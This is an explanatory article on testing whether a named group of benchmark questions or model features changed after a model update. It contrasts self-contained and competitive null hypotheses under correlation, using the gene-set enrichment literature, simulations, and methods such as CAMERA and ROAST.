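# Testing whether a named group of benchmark items or model features shifted after a change: self-contained and competitive null hypotheses under correlation

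## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Developers who update a language model usually run the new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and compare its score with the old version's. They also want to know how performance changed on parts of the benchmark, such as the medical or coding questions. Deciding whether performance on one part has really changed is a statistical testing problem. Biologists faced the same problem earlier with sets of genes, and they disagreed about what it means for a set to have changed.

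A benchmark has 2,000 questions, 200 of them medical. After an update, a model's score falls by 3 percentage points on the medical questions and by 2.5 points on the other 1,800. Did the model regress on medicine?

A hospital that uses the model only for medicine wants to know whether the new version answers medical questions worse than the old one did, regardless of how it does on the other 1,800 questions. An engineer looking for the cause wants to know whether the update hurt medicine more than it hurt everything else. A drop of about 2.5 points across the whole benchmark suggests a general fault, perhaps a change in how the model formats its answers, and only the remaining half point could be specific to medicine. The answer to the hospital's question can therefore be yes even when the answer to the engineer's is no.

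### Paired differences and p-values

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. A question's paired difference is its score after the update minus its score before, so it is −1 if the model newly gets the question wrong, +1 if the model newly gets it right, and 0 if nothing changed. The paired differences add up to −6 for a 3-point fall on the 200 medical questions and −45 for a 2.5-point fall on the 1,800 others. In the simplest case, every question that changed went from right to wrong, six in medicine and 45 elsewhere.

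The 200 medical questions are the group, the set of items that the evaluator names before seeing any results. The other 1,800 questions in the study are its complement. Naming the group first matters because anyone who picks the worst 200 questions afterwards will find a fall.

A null hypothesis is the statement of "no effect" that a test can reject. For the hospital, it is that no medical question became harder or easier for the model. Some results would change even if this were true, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But if nothing has changed, a question that flips is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance that six flips all go from right to wrong is then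 1 in 64, or 1.6%, the same as the chance of six tails in a row.

That figure is a p-value, which *The ASA Statement on p values* (American Statistical Association, 2016) informally defines as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of getting a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed.

The engineer's null hypothesis is that medicine did no worse than the rest. A quick way to test it is to draw 200 questions at random from all 2,000, which include 51 that the model newly gets wrong. On average the draw contains 5.1 of the 51, and about 40% of draws contain six or more. So the same data give a p-value of 1.6% for medicine alone and 40% for medicine against the rest. At the customary threshold of 5%, the hospital may conclude that medicine got worse, but the engineer cannot conclude that it got worse than the rest.

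The threshold is meant to control the false-positive rate, the share of true null hypotheses that a test wrongly rejects. A team that applies a 5% threshold to 100 updates, none of which affected medicine, should expect no more than about five false alarms. If it gets 30, the test is faulty, even if each p-value looks plausible on its own.

The p-value depends on more than the size of the fall. If 16 medical questions had gone wrong and ten had come right, the score would still have dropped by 3 points, but 26 coin tosses give 16 or more tails 16% of the time. Working with the differences on individual questions does help, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and subtraction removes the shared difficulty. Miller (2024) recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to catch a 3-point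 difference 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9. (Miller derives that variance from evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions actually give 1/12, and 727 questions.) With 200 questions and Miller's variance, the same formula gives 6.6 points as the smallest reliably detectable change. Six flips in one direction and none in the other is an unusually clear result, and most real groups of this size will give less clear ones.

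### Sampling units and correlation

Each p-value refers to a different imagined repetition of the study. For the hospital's 1.6%, the evaluator asks both models the same questions again, and only the answers vary. For the engineer's 40%, the evaluator keeps the results and redraws the questions. The sampling unit is whatever the repetition would draw again, so it is the answer for the hospital and the question for the engineer. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, insist on this point because a p-value describes replications and means little unless we know what a replication would replace.

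The hospital has other choices too. Miller treats benchmark questions as draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions, so that the score measures a skill and not just success on one list. The developers could also repeat the update with different random settings and get a slightly different model, which would make the training run the sampling unit. Neither p-value above covers variation between training runs. If the evaluator sets the model to give the same answer every time, six medical questions on the list certainly got worse, and the only doubt left is about other questions and other training runs.

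All of this arithmetic assumes that the units are independent. Suppose instead that 100 of the medical questions concern a single patient record, and the model passes all 100 if it reads the record correctly and fails all 100 if it misreads it. The 100 questions then carry only as much information as one. Say that chance alone gives the paired difference of a single question a standard deviation of 0.4, or 40 points. Averaging over 100 independent questions would reduce this to 4 points because the errors would mostly cancel, but here the questions all move together, so nothing cancels and it stays at 40. The variance inflation factor is how many times larger correlation makes the variance of a group's average. It is 100 here and would be 1 for independent questions. In the coin-toss calculation, if the six medical questions that went wrong all depend on that one record, they count as a single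 tail, and the p-value is 50%.

Statisticians call items that are drawn together a cluster, and real benchmarks contain many of them. Miller describes the standard error that allows for clusters as a sliding scale between full independence and the case where each cluster counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading-comprehension benchmark, it added only 10%. These figures are for one model's score, and the differences between two versions could be more or less strongly correlated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

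### The same problem in genomics

A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical experiment, in which biologists compare two kinds of sample, such as tumours that respond to a drug and tumours that resist it, and rank the genes by how much they differ. The ranking is often hard to use, because either no single gene stands out from the noise or hundreds do, with no visible theme. Biologists therefore want to test named sets, such as all the genes in one metabolic pathway. A 20% rise in the activity of every gene in a pathway may matter more than a 20-fold rise in one gene. In the muscle of people with diabetes, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation (a main step in how cells obtain energy) were only 20% less active on average, but the set as a whole gave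 a clear signal.

Genes that work together also fluctuate together, so the problem with the patient record also arises here. *Discovering statistically significant pathways in expression profiling studies* (Tian, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with three genes, two of which rise and fall together. In a ranking of the three, those two are adjacent more often than a random pair would be. They are therefore not a random sample of the three, even though none of the genes has any connection with the disease.

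Goeman and Bühlmann simulate an extreme case of correlation with 10,000 genes and 20 subjects. They use the most popular test of the time, which counts how many of a set's genes appear on the list of changed genes, much as the engineer counted medical questions among the 51. No gene truly differs between the two halves of the sample, but the 100 genes in each set are perfect copies of one another, so either all 100 get onto the list or none do. All 100 get on by chance 5% of the time. The test then gives a p-value of practically zero, so its false-positive rate is 5% even when the biologist requires a p-value below one in a million.

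Much of the vocabulary applies directly to AI models. It covers benchmark questions and may also cover features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) to which researchers have given a human-readable meaning. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few entries in a long list called the dictionary.

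| Genomics | Benchmark | Model internals |
|---|---|---|
| gene | question | feature |
| named gene set | named group of questions | named group of features |
| all other genes on the array | all other questions | the rest of the dictionary |
| difference between two kinds of sample | difference between old and new model | difference between old and new model |
| subject | open | open |

The last row is awkward because an update has only one old model and one new one. A microarray study might have ten patients and ten controls, and the variation among them shows how much each gene fluctuates by itself and which genes fluctuate together. Repeated answers, prompts or training runs could stand in for subjects, but each would give the p-value a different meaning. A search of arXiv found no published work that applies the biologists' two null hypotheses to benchmark items or model features. One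 search is weak evidence that no such work exists, so researchers should look again. For now, the case for applying these hypotheses to models rests on reasoning from genomics results, not on experiments with models.

### The two null hypotheses

Let βᵢ denote the true change in item i. For a question, this is the change in the model's long-run chance of answering it correctly. The observed paired difference is βᵢ plus noise, and the correlation discussed above is between the noise in different items. The shift is the average of βᵢ over the group. The 3-point fall in medicine is an estimate of the shift, and the true fall could well be 1 point or 5.

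Call the group G. The self-contained null is the hypothesis that nothing in the group changed, whatever happened elsewhere:

βᵢ = 0 for every item i in G.

The competitive null is the hypothesis that the group changed no more than its complement. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, put it in terms of averages:

mean of βᵢ over G = mean of βᵢ over the complement of G.

The hospital is testing the self-contained null, and the engineer is testing the competitive one. Under the engineer's one-directional version, the group's mean is no lower than the complement's. Tian and colleagues separated the two hypotheses in 2005, calling them "related but not equivalent", and Goeman and Bühlmann later gave them their present names.

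If the update made every one of the 2,000 questions harder by the same amount, the competitive null would be true for medicine, but the self-contained null would be false because all 200 medical questions changed. Wu and Smyth likewise observe that the competitive null can hold for a set of genes even when most of the set has changed. Conversely, if an update improves everything except medicine by 2 points, the self-contained null is true because medicine did not change, but the competitive null is false because medicine improved less than the rest. Goeman and Bühlmann write that the self-contained null generally implies the competitive one. This is correct for their wording, in which the genes in the set are "at most as often" changed as the others, but not when the comparison is between averages of signed changes.

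Averages can also hide changes. If half the medical questions became 10 points easier and half became 10 points harder, the average shift would be zero even though every medical question had changed. The gap between medicine and an unchanged complement would also be zero. For such cases, Wu and Smyth offer a second form of the competitive null, which compares the average size of the changes and ignores their signs.

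Both hypotheses concern only the βᵢ, so either can be true whether the items are independent or strongly correlated. The engineer's test with the pile of questions also assumes that the 200 medical questions are a random draw from the 2,000, which its null does not require. The test may therefore reject because medicine truly fell further, or only because medical questions rise and fall together.

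Goeman and Bühlmann concluded that biologists should prefer the self-contained null, while Wu and Smyth tried to repair the competitive test by estimating the correlation and allowing for it. The competitive test is still used. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* applies Wu and Smyth's method to gene sets from a 2026 database release. Some of its tests estimate the correlation from the data, while others fix it at a chosen value of 0.01 or 0.05.

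## The case for testing the group on its own

In 2007, Goeman and Bühlmann objected to two common practices in gene set testing. Most methods compared the genes in a set with the genes outside it, and most calculated the p-value as if the genes, rather than the subjects, were the sample. These practices usually went together, but they are separate choices. The evidence is much stronger against treating genes as the sample than against comparing a set with the genes outside it.

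### Leaving out the complement

Goeman and Bühlmann built a self-contained version of the overlap test to study the choice of null by itself. The overlap test is a popular method that counts how many of a set's genes are on the list of changed genes. In the self-contained version, the biologist fixes a cut-off, say 0.05, and counts the genes in the set whose individual p-values fall below it, ignoring genes outside the set. If no gene in the set changed and the genes are independent, each has a 5% chance of passing the cut-off, so a set of 100 should yield about five. The binomial distribution gives the probability of any higher count.

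For a set of one gene, the self-contained test is the same as the ordinary test of that gene. Now suppose 40% of the genes on the array are on the list of changed genes, and a biologist uses the overlap test on a set containing just one of the listed genes. A randomly drawn gene would be on the list 40% of the time, so the test gives a p-value of 0.4, even if the gene's own p-value is one in a billion. Goeman and Bühlmann think this unnecessarily separates testing sets from testing genes. Whether it is a defect depends on what the biologist wants to know. Someone who asks whether a set stands out from the rest would presumably ask the same about a single gene, and one changed gene does not stand out when 40% of genes have changed.

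At the other extreme, the set contains every gene on the array. A competitive test cannot be used here because there are no genes outside the set to compare with. A self-contained test still works, and its null is that no gene changed. Goeman and Bühlmann recommend it as a preliminary check on the data, since a biologist who cannot reject that null has little hope of finding anything more specific.

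They also argue that a self-contained test will almost always have more power, meaning a better chance of rejecting a false null. Suppose 30 of a set's 100 genes pass the cut-off of 0.05. Chance alone would give about five, so the self-contained test rejects easily. The overlap test also rejects if only 5% of the other genes pass, but not if 30% do. A competitive test therefore has somewhat less power, but rejecting its null supports a stronger claim. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (2022), which reviews earlier comparisons of the methods, reports that self-contained tests generally had more power.

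A self-contained test rejects more often partly because it responds to more kinds of change, including any that the group shares with everything else. It is no better at detecting changes specific to the group.

The argument from what the two null hypotheses mean is harder to dispute. Whether the self-contained null, "no gene in this set changed", is true depends only on the genes in the set. The competitive null compares the set with the other genes on the array, so it can switch from true to false when someone adds or removes genes outside the set.

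### Subjects or genes as the sample

In an ordinary experiment, a biologist might recruit 20 subjects and measure the same 10,000 genes in each. Statisticians assume that the subjects are independent of one another but allow the measurements from one subject to be correlated in any way. Repeating the experiment means recruiting 20 new subjects and measuring the same genes.

The overlap test reverses these roles. It treats the 10,000 genes as independent draws from an urn and classifies each by whether it belongs to the set and whether it is on the list of changed genes. It then tests whether genes in the set appear on the list more often than expected by chance. Repeating this experiment would mean drawing new genes and measuring them in the same 20 people.

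The urn model treats genes, rather than patients, as the sample. A small p-value from it gives some confidence that the pattern would reappear on a different array with the same patients, but biologists want to know whether it would reappear in different patients. The urn model also increases the sample size from 20 patients to 10,000 genes. Goeman and Bühlmann write that the resulting gain in power is not real, because it depends on genes being independent.

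Goeman and Bühlmann's best illustration is iGA, a method whose developers, Breitling and colleagues, wrote that it could give statistically meaningful results "without any experimental replication", from a single array comparing one pair of subjects. Within the urn model this is correct. If the genes in a set consistently differ greatly between these two people, the p-value will be small, but it gives no information about any other pair. Goeman and Bühlmann then apply the claim to a set of one gene. If it held, a biologist could establish that the gene differs between patients and controls by measuring one patient and one control, which nobody would accept.

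If a test samples subjects and the array carries only one gene from a pathway, a tiny p-value for that gene doesn't justify any conclusion about the pathway's other genes. Biologists can usually accept this limit because the genes, unlike the patients, are a fixed list. Benchmark questions are less clearly fixed, so this argument transfers less easily to benchmarks than the others do.

### How badly the overlap test fails

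The sets of identical genes described earlier are the extreme case of a simulation in which Goeman and Bühlmann varied the correlation between genes. Each data set had 10,000 genes and 20 subjects, ten in each of two classes. They divided the genes into 100 sets of 100, gave every pair of genes within a set the same correlation, and left genes in different sets uncorrelated. They tested every gene at a threshold of 5%, put the significant genes on the list, and ran the overlap test on each set. They simulated 5,000 data sets at each level of correlation, which gave 500,000 set p-values per level. No gene truly differed between the classes, so every rejection was a false positive.

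| Correlation within a set | Rejected at nominal 5% | Rejected at nominal 1% | Rejected at nominal 0.1% | Rejected at nominal one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.61% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.64% | 0.061% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 12% | 10% | 8.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test rejects 7.8% of sets at a nominal 1% level, about eight times the nominal rate, and 4.9% at a nominal 0.1% level, 49 times the nominal rate. The relative error gets worse as the threshold gets stricter, which is a problem for a biologist who tests thousands of sets and has to use a very strict threshold to avoid too many chance findings.

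Correlation between genes causes more false positives in the overlap test because it widens the spread in how many genes pass the cut-off. On average, about five genes in a set of 100 pass by chance, whether or not they are correlated. If the genes are independent, the count stays close to five, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If they are correlated, many sets have no gene that passes and a few have 20 or 30. The overlap test assumes independence, which would make a count of 20 nearly impossible, so it rejects the null hypothesis.

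Real gene sets may or may not be correlated enough for this to matter. Caballé-Mestres, Berenguer-Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini (2023) modelled their simulations in *Roastgsa* on two well-known gene sets. The average correlation was 0.10 in the set of genes involved in inflammation and 0.27 in the set of genes that respond to the antiviral protein interferon. By Goeman and Bühlmann's figures, the overlap test would be roughly sound at 0.10, but at 0.3 it produces seven times as many false positives as it should at the 0.1% level. Both comparisons are rough, since the simulated sets behind those figures all have 100 genes and a perfectly even correlation.

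The simulation supports the argument about sampling but not the argument about the null, because no gene changed in any data set and so both the self-contained and competitive nulls were true. The binomial version of the self-contained test would also have failed. It ignores the genes outside the group, but it still assumes that the genes inside it are independent. With 100 identical genes, it would give a p-value of practically zero in 5% of data sets.

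### Shuffling the subjects

Goeman and Bühlmann therefore recommend changing both the null hypothesis and the sample. Their procedure still counts the genes below the cut-off but doesn't use the binomial distribution. The following steps show the procedure for ten patients, ten controls and a set of 100 genes.

1. Test each gene in the set for a difference between patients and controls, and count how many have a p-value below 0.05. Say the count is 22.
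2. Shuffle the labels "patient" and "control" among the 20 subjects. Leave each subject's gene measurements as they are.
3. Recalculate the p-value of every gene in the set with the shuffled labels, and count again how many fall below 0.05.
4. Repeat the shuffling thousands of times. The p-value of the set is the share of shuffles that give a count as high as 22.

If the labels are unrelated to the genes, the true labels are just one possible arrangement, so their count is no more likely to be high than the count from any shuffle. Shuffling the labels accounts for correlation because each subject's 100 measurements stay together. Genes that rise and fall together in the real data also do so in every shuffle, so the shuffled counts have the right spread. If strong correlation often produces counts of 22 by chance, many shuffles will reach 22 and the p-value will be large.

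Goeman and Bühlmann's published procedure counts only the shuffles whose count exceeds the observed one, but it should also include ties. With the 100 identical genes, no shuffle can exceed an observed count of 100, so their rule would give a p-value of zero, the same error that the overlap test makes. Including ties gives the correct p-value of about 5%. Treating the real arrangement as one of the possibilities also prevents a p-value of zero. If *b* of *N* random rearrangements are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is then (*b* + 1)/(*N* + 1). The manual page on RDocumentation for ROAST, a method described below, gives this formula.

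Shuffling requires enough subjects. There are 184,756 ways to relabel ten patients and ten controls, but only 20 ways to relabel three and three. Half of those 20 are mirror images of the other half and give the same count, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. *Statistical methods for microarray data* (Goeman, 2006) gives a minimum of four subjects in each class for a 5% threshold. With one subject on each side, such as one old model and one new one, shuffling cannot give a small p-value. It is also unsuitable when the subjects are not interchangeable, for instance because they differ in age or the measurements form a time series.

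### The global test and ROAST

Counting genes below a p-value cut-off discards information, because with a cut-off of 0.05, a gene with a p-value of 0.06 adds nothing to the count. Goeman and colleagues had already proposed a self-contained test without a cut-off, called the global test. It starts from a regression that predicts each subject's class from all the genes in the set. With more genes than subjects, the regression can't estimate a separate coefficient for each gene, so the global test treats the coefficients as random draws from a distribution with a mean of zero and tests whether its variance is zero. If it is, every coefficient is zero and the set is unrelated to the class.

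The resulting statistic is an average over the *m* genes in the set:

Q = (1/m) Σᵢ Qᵢ, where Qᵢ = [Σₛ xᵢₛ(yₛ − ȳ)]² / v.

Here xᵢₛ is the activity of gene *i* in subject *s*, yₛ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, ȳ is the average of the yₛ, and *v* is their variance. Each Qᵢ measures how strongly gene *i* is associated with the class, and is the value the test would give for that gene alone. Squaring keeps increases and decreases in gene activity from cancelling out. Genes that vary a lot between subjects have more influence on Q. Goeman shows that Q can also be read as a comparison between subjects, since it is large when subjects with similar gene activity tend to belong to the same class. The test's average power is highest when many genes each have a small effect, a pattern that a count of individually significant genes can easily miss.

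*ROAST* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2010) addresses the shortage of subjects by replacing shuffling with rotation. One gene's measurements in *n* subjects form a list of *n* numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. Shuffling the subjects reorders the numbers, so it can move the arrow to only a limited number of positions. If the noise follows a normal distribution, however, every direction is equally likely once the effects in the model have been removed, so the statistician may turn the arrow to any angle. *Moment based gene set tests* (2015) describes this as multiplying the data by a random orthogonal matrix, the mathematical form of a rotation. Applying the same rotation to all the genes preserves the correlation between them.

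ROAST can draw any number of rotations, so its p-value is not limited to a few coarse steps when the experiment is small. It also works with any design that a linear model can describe, including designs that adjust for age or batch. However, it assumes normality, which shuffling does not. It also needs at least a little replication, because with one subject in each class there is no residual noise to rotate.

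### When almost every group is significant

The main objection to self-contained tests is that they can be too powerful. If a large share of genes has changed, nearly every set contains some of them, and a list on which every set is significant doesn't help a biologist. *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* (2011) gives a related objection, that a single changed gene may be enough to reject the null for a whole set. Reporting an estimate of the shift next to the p-value would reveal most such cases, but it would not shorten the list when changes are that widespread.

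Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge the problem and attribute much of it to the assumption of independence, which makes the binomial version reject too often. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Goeman had the same problem with the global test, which does not assume independence, on data from 72 patients with two types of leukaemia. The p-value was about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ for all 7,129 genes together and about 10⁻¹⁸ for the 94 measured genes involved in cell division. Of ten gene sets whose results the software manual prints as a sample, seven had p-values below 5%, and the other three had no more than ten genes each.

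To find out whether the cell-division genes were unusual, Goeman drew 1,000 random sets of 94 genes and tested each one. About 28% had a lower p-value than the cell-division genes. The cell-division genes do differ between the two leukaemias, but many random sets of genes differ more. This comparison is useful as a description, but using it as a test would bring back the gene-sampling model, which treats the 94 genes as a random draw and ignores their correlation.

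A similar pattern appears in diseases other than leukaemia. In *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020) ran ten methods on 75 data sets covering 42 diseases. The global test and SAMGS, both self-contained methods, often called every gene set significant, while several competitive methods often called none.

Breast cancer research shows how this can mislead. Researchers often find a set of genes that marks some process, such as wound healing, show that the set's activity predicts how long patients survive, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, applied the same reasoning to sets of genes with no plausible link to cancer. They summarised each set as one score per patient,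 split 295 patients at the median score, and compared the survival of the two halves. A set of genes that respond to laughter after a meal predicted survival, as did a set from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice.

Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes also predicted survival at the 5% threshold. Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same size and found that 28 were not significantly better. Eleven did worse than the typical random set.

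These p-values reflect real associations with survival, unlike the overlap test's false positives. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and Venet and colleagues found that 58% of the genes on the array were correlated with an index of cell growth. A random set of 100 genes will therefore include dozens that are associated with survival, so the self-contained null is false for that set and the test should reject it. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for the growth index, the random sets lost almost all their power to predict survival.

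Growth is not the only possible cause. *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival is evident* (Shimoni, 2018) repeated the analysis on 34 cancer data sets, with 5,000 random sets of 64 genes in each. Random sets predicted survival more often than expected by chance in 17 of the data sets, and adjusting for growth removed the excess in only two of those 17. Shimoni suspects that many data sets mix subtypes of cancer that differ both in survival and in the activity of a large share of all genes. The most extreme result fits this explanation, since 99% of random sets predicted survival in a data set that combined two kinds of brain tumour.

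*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013), which defends its own signature, points out in reply to Venet that the gene sets with no link to cancer predicted survival only weakly and were tested on one group of patients. This is a fair criticism of the laughter genes result, but the general finding still stands because Venet and colleagues repeated their broader analysis on a second group of patients, and about half of 1,890 gene sets from across biomedicine still predicted survival.

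The better reply to the objection is that the choice of null should depend on the question. Venet and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a process drives breast cancer has to show that its genes predict survival better than random genes do. They add that their results don't apply to the clinical use of gene signatures, because a marker can be accurate without revealing anything about the mechanism. A self-contained test therefore suits a doctor who wants a prognosis, just as it suits the hospital that uses a model only for medicine. But after a change that affects almost everything, it could mislead a biologist looking for a mechanism, just as it could mislead the engineer.

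Goeman and Bühlmann largely accepted this. They wrote that the choice should depend on the biological interpretation of the null, and that the self-contained null may be of no interest when cancerous tissue is compared with normal tissue, because nobody expects it to be true for any set. But they advised against competitive tests because they believed that the competitive null was inseparable from the gene-sampling model, so that no valid p-value was available for it. Wu and Smyth's version of that null, which states that two averages are equal, does not assume that genes are sampled. It lacked only a p-value that stays valid when genes are correlated, and Wu and Smyth designed their method, CAMERA, to supply one.

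## The case for testing the group against the rest

Wu and Smyth argued in 2012 that when almost every gene set has changed, the useful question is which sets changed most, and that answering it requires a comparison with the other genes. They considered self-contained tests suitable for finding out whether one particular process matters in an experiment, and competitive tests for separating the most important processes from the less important. Competitive tests were by far the more popular, they noted, despite several published warnings about correlation. They suspected that biologists ignored the warnings because they had no satisfactory alternative.

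Earlier papers often left the competitive null vague or stated it in terms of test statistics. Wu and Smyth state it in terms of average true changes, so it can hold even if the genes in a set are correlated and a biologist chose the set on purpose. The urn model, which treats genes as independent random draws, is therefore only one way to calculate a p-value, and a statistician can replace it and keep the same null.

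Under this definition, adding genes to the array can still turn a true null into a false one, as Goeman and Bühlmann object. This objection matters less in genomics than it might elsewhere, because Wu and Smyth assume an array that covers more or less the whole genome, which gives "all the other genes" a natural meaning.

### The older tests and the assumption they share

The overlap test starts from a two-by-two table. For the benchmark on which the updated model newly gets 51 questions wrong, the table looks like this:

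| | Newly wrong | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Not medical | 45 | 1,755 | 1,800 |
| Total | 51 | 1,949 | 2,000 |

If the medical questions were a random draw of 200 from the 2,000, the chance that exactly *k* of them are newly wrong would be

C(51, *k*) × C(1949, 200 − *k*) / C(2000, 200),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up these chances for six or more gives the engineer's p-value of about 40%.

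Gene-label shuffling uses the size of each change, whereas the overlap table records only whether each item is on the list. The biologist calculates a statistic zᵢ for every gene, usually a t-statistic (the observed change divided by its standard error), and averages these over the set. She then uses a computer to draw thousands of random sets of the same size from the array. The p-value is the share of all sets, including the real one, whose average is at least as high as the real set's. The PAGE method uses a normal approximation instead of random draws.

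The rank-sum test replaces each gene's statistic with its rank among all the genes, so one extreme gene can't dominate the average. If every ordering of the genes were equally likely, the sum of the ranks in a set of *m*₁ genes, with *m*₂ genes outside it, would have a variance of *m*₁*m*₂(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + 1)/12. For a set of 100 genes on an array of 10,000, the set's average rank would have a mean of 5,000.5 and a standard deviation of 287. At the 5% threshold, the test rejects when the set's average rank is more than about 563 places from the middle.

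All of these methods compare the real set with random sets, so they assume that its genes are no more correlated than randomly chosen genes. The genes of one pathway usually are more correlated, so their average varies more by chance than the average of a random set. Love (2015), in *Gene sets & correlation*, guesses that this correlation comes mainly from uncorrected batch effects (samples processed together share measurement errors), then from the duplication of large stretches of DNA in cancer, and then from the networks through which genes regulate one another. If that order is right, much of the correlation is unrelated to the biology that defines the set.

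*Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* (2014) reports that methodologists had strongly discouraged tests that assume independence and usually recommended shuffling the subjects' labels instead. Wu and Smyth object that this shuffling needs many replicates and changes the hypothesis being tested, so they looked for a way to correct the competitive test directly.

### Deriving the variance inflation factor

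Suppose nothing has truly changed and each zᵢ has a variance of 1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. A set of *m* genes has *m* variances, each equal to 1, and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different genes. The covariance of each pair equals its correlation, because the variances are 1. If ρ is the average correlation over all the pairs, then

Var(z₁ + … + zₘ) = *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ.

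The average is the sum divided by *m*, so its variance is smaller by a factor of *m*²:

Var(z̄) = [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*.

Independent genes would give 1/*m*. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, is therefore

VIF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Only the average correlation enters the formula, so the correlations don't all have to be equal. Strictly, ρ is the correlation between test statistics. Love notes that this equals the correlation between measurements of gene activity when the statistic is a simple difference of averages, and nearly equals it for t-statistics.

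For 100 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the true standard error is √5.95 ≈ 2.44 times the one that a test assuming independence would use. Such a test rejects at the 5% level when the average is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from zero, which is only 0.80 true standard errors. If the average is normally distributed, the false-positive rate is therefore about 42% instead of 5%.

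A correlation of 0.05 would be almost invisible in a plot of two genes against each other, but it greatly increases the variance of a 100-gene average because 100 genes form 4,950 pairs. As *The Limitations of Simple Gene Set Enrichment Analysis Assuming Gene Independence* (2011) points out, the effect depends roughly on the product of the correlation and the size of the set, so even a weak correlation can matter a lot in a large set. Correlation also limits how much a biologist can gain by enlarging a set. With a VIF of 5.95, the 100 genes carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.05 no set, however large, carries more information than 20 independent genes.

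Wu and Smyth tested the prediction on 10,000 simulated experiments, each comparing two groups of four arrays with 10,000 genes. No gene truly differed between the groups. The 100 genes in the set had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, and all the other genes were uncorrelated.

| Nominal false-positive rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the VIF, with no correction | 29% | 42% | 50% |
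| Label shuffling | 27.8% | 41.6% | 49.5% |
| Rank-sum test | 28.3% | 41.4% | 49.6% |
| PAGE | 24.4% | 37.1% | 45.0% |
| CAMERA | 0.9% | 4.8% | 9.9% |

The formula predicts the failure rate of label shuffling to within about a percentage point. Using ranks barely helps, although Wu and Smyth show that it slightly reduces the VIF.

These rates seem to conflict with Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation, in which the overlap test was roughly sound even at a correlation of 0.1. Much of the difference is probably because the tests measure different things. Noise that pushes every gene in a set slightly upwards moves their average by the full amount. It has much less effect on a count of genes that changed in either direction, because it pushes some genes above the upper cut-off and brings about as many back inside the lower one. At a correlation of 0.05 and a cut-off of 5%, the variance of the count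 for 100 genes is multiplied by only about 1.1, compared with 5.95 for the average. If the list includes only genes that rose, the factor is about 1.8. The overlap test is relatively safe at weak correlations because it ignores the size and direction of each change, but this also makes it worse at detecting small, consistent shifts.

### How CAMERA works

CAMERA estimates the variance inflation factor (VIF) from the data and uses it to increase the standard error. With four patients and four controls, a biologist would run the test as follows.

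1. Fit a linear model to each gene. Here the model is just two averages, one for patients and one for controls. Turn the difference between them into a statistic zᵢ that follows a standard normal distribution if the gene did not change.
2. Subtract the fitted averages from the measurements. What remains, the residuals, shows how each gene varies among subjects of the same kind.
3. Reduce the eight residuals of each gene to six independent ones. Two are redundant because the residuals add up to zero within each group. In general, *n* samples and *p* fitted coefficients leave *d* = *n* − *p* residual degrees of freedom.
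4. Rescale each gene's residuals so that their mean square is 1. For each of the six, add up the values of all *m* genes in the set and square the total. The average of these squares, divided by *m*, is the estimated VIF.
5. Compare the set's average statistic with the complement's, using the wider standard error.
6. Get the p-value from a t-distribution with *d* degrees of freedom.

The fourth step works because independent residuals mostly cancel when added, so their squared total is about *m* and the VIF is about 1. If the genes were exact copies, the squared total would average *m*² and the VIF would be *m*. The estimated correlation is (VIF − 1)/(*m* − 1).

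Subtracting the averages in the second step separates correlation from a real shift. If a disease raises all 100 genes, the increase is part of the patients' average, so subtracting that average removes it from the residuals. Only the genes' tendency to vary together from one patient to another remains.

*A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes out the statistic in the fifth step. With *M* genes in the complement, it is equivalent to

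T = (z̄ of the group − z̄ of the complement) / [*s* × √(VIF/*m* + 1/*M*)],

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the zᵢ within the group and within the complement. With a VIF of 1, this is the ordinary t-test for comparing two averages.

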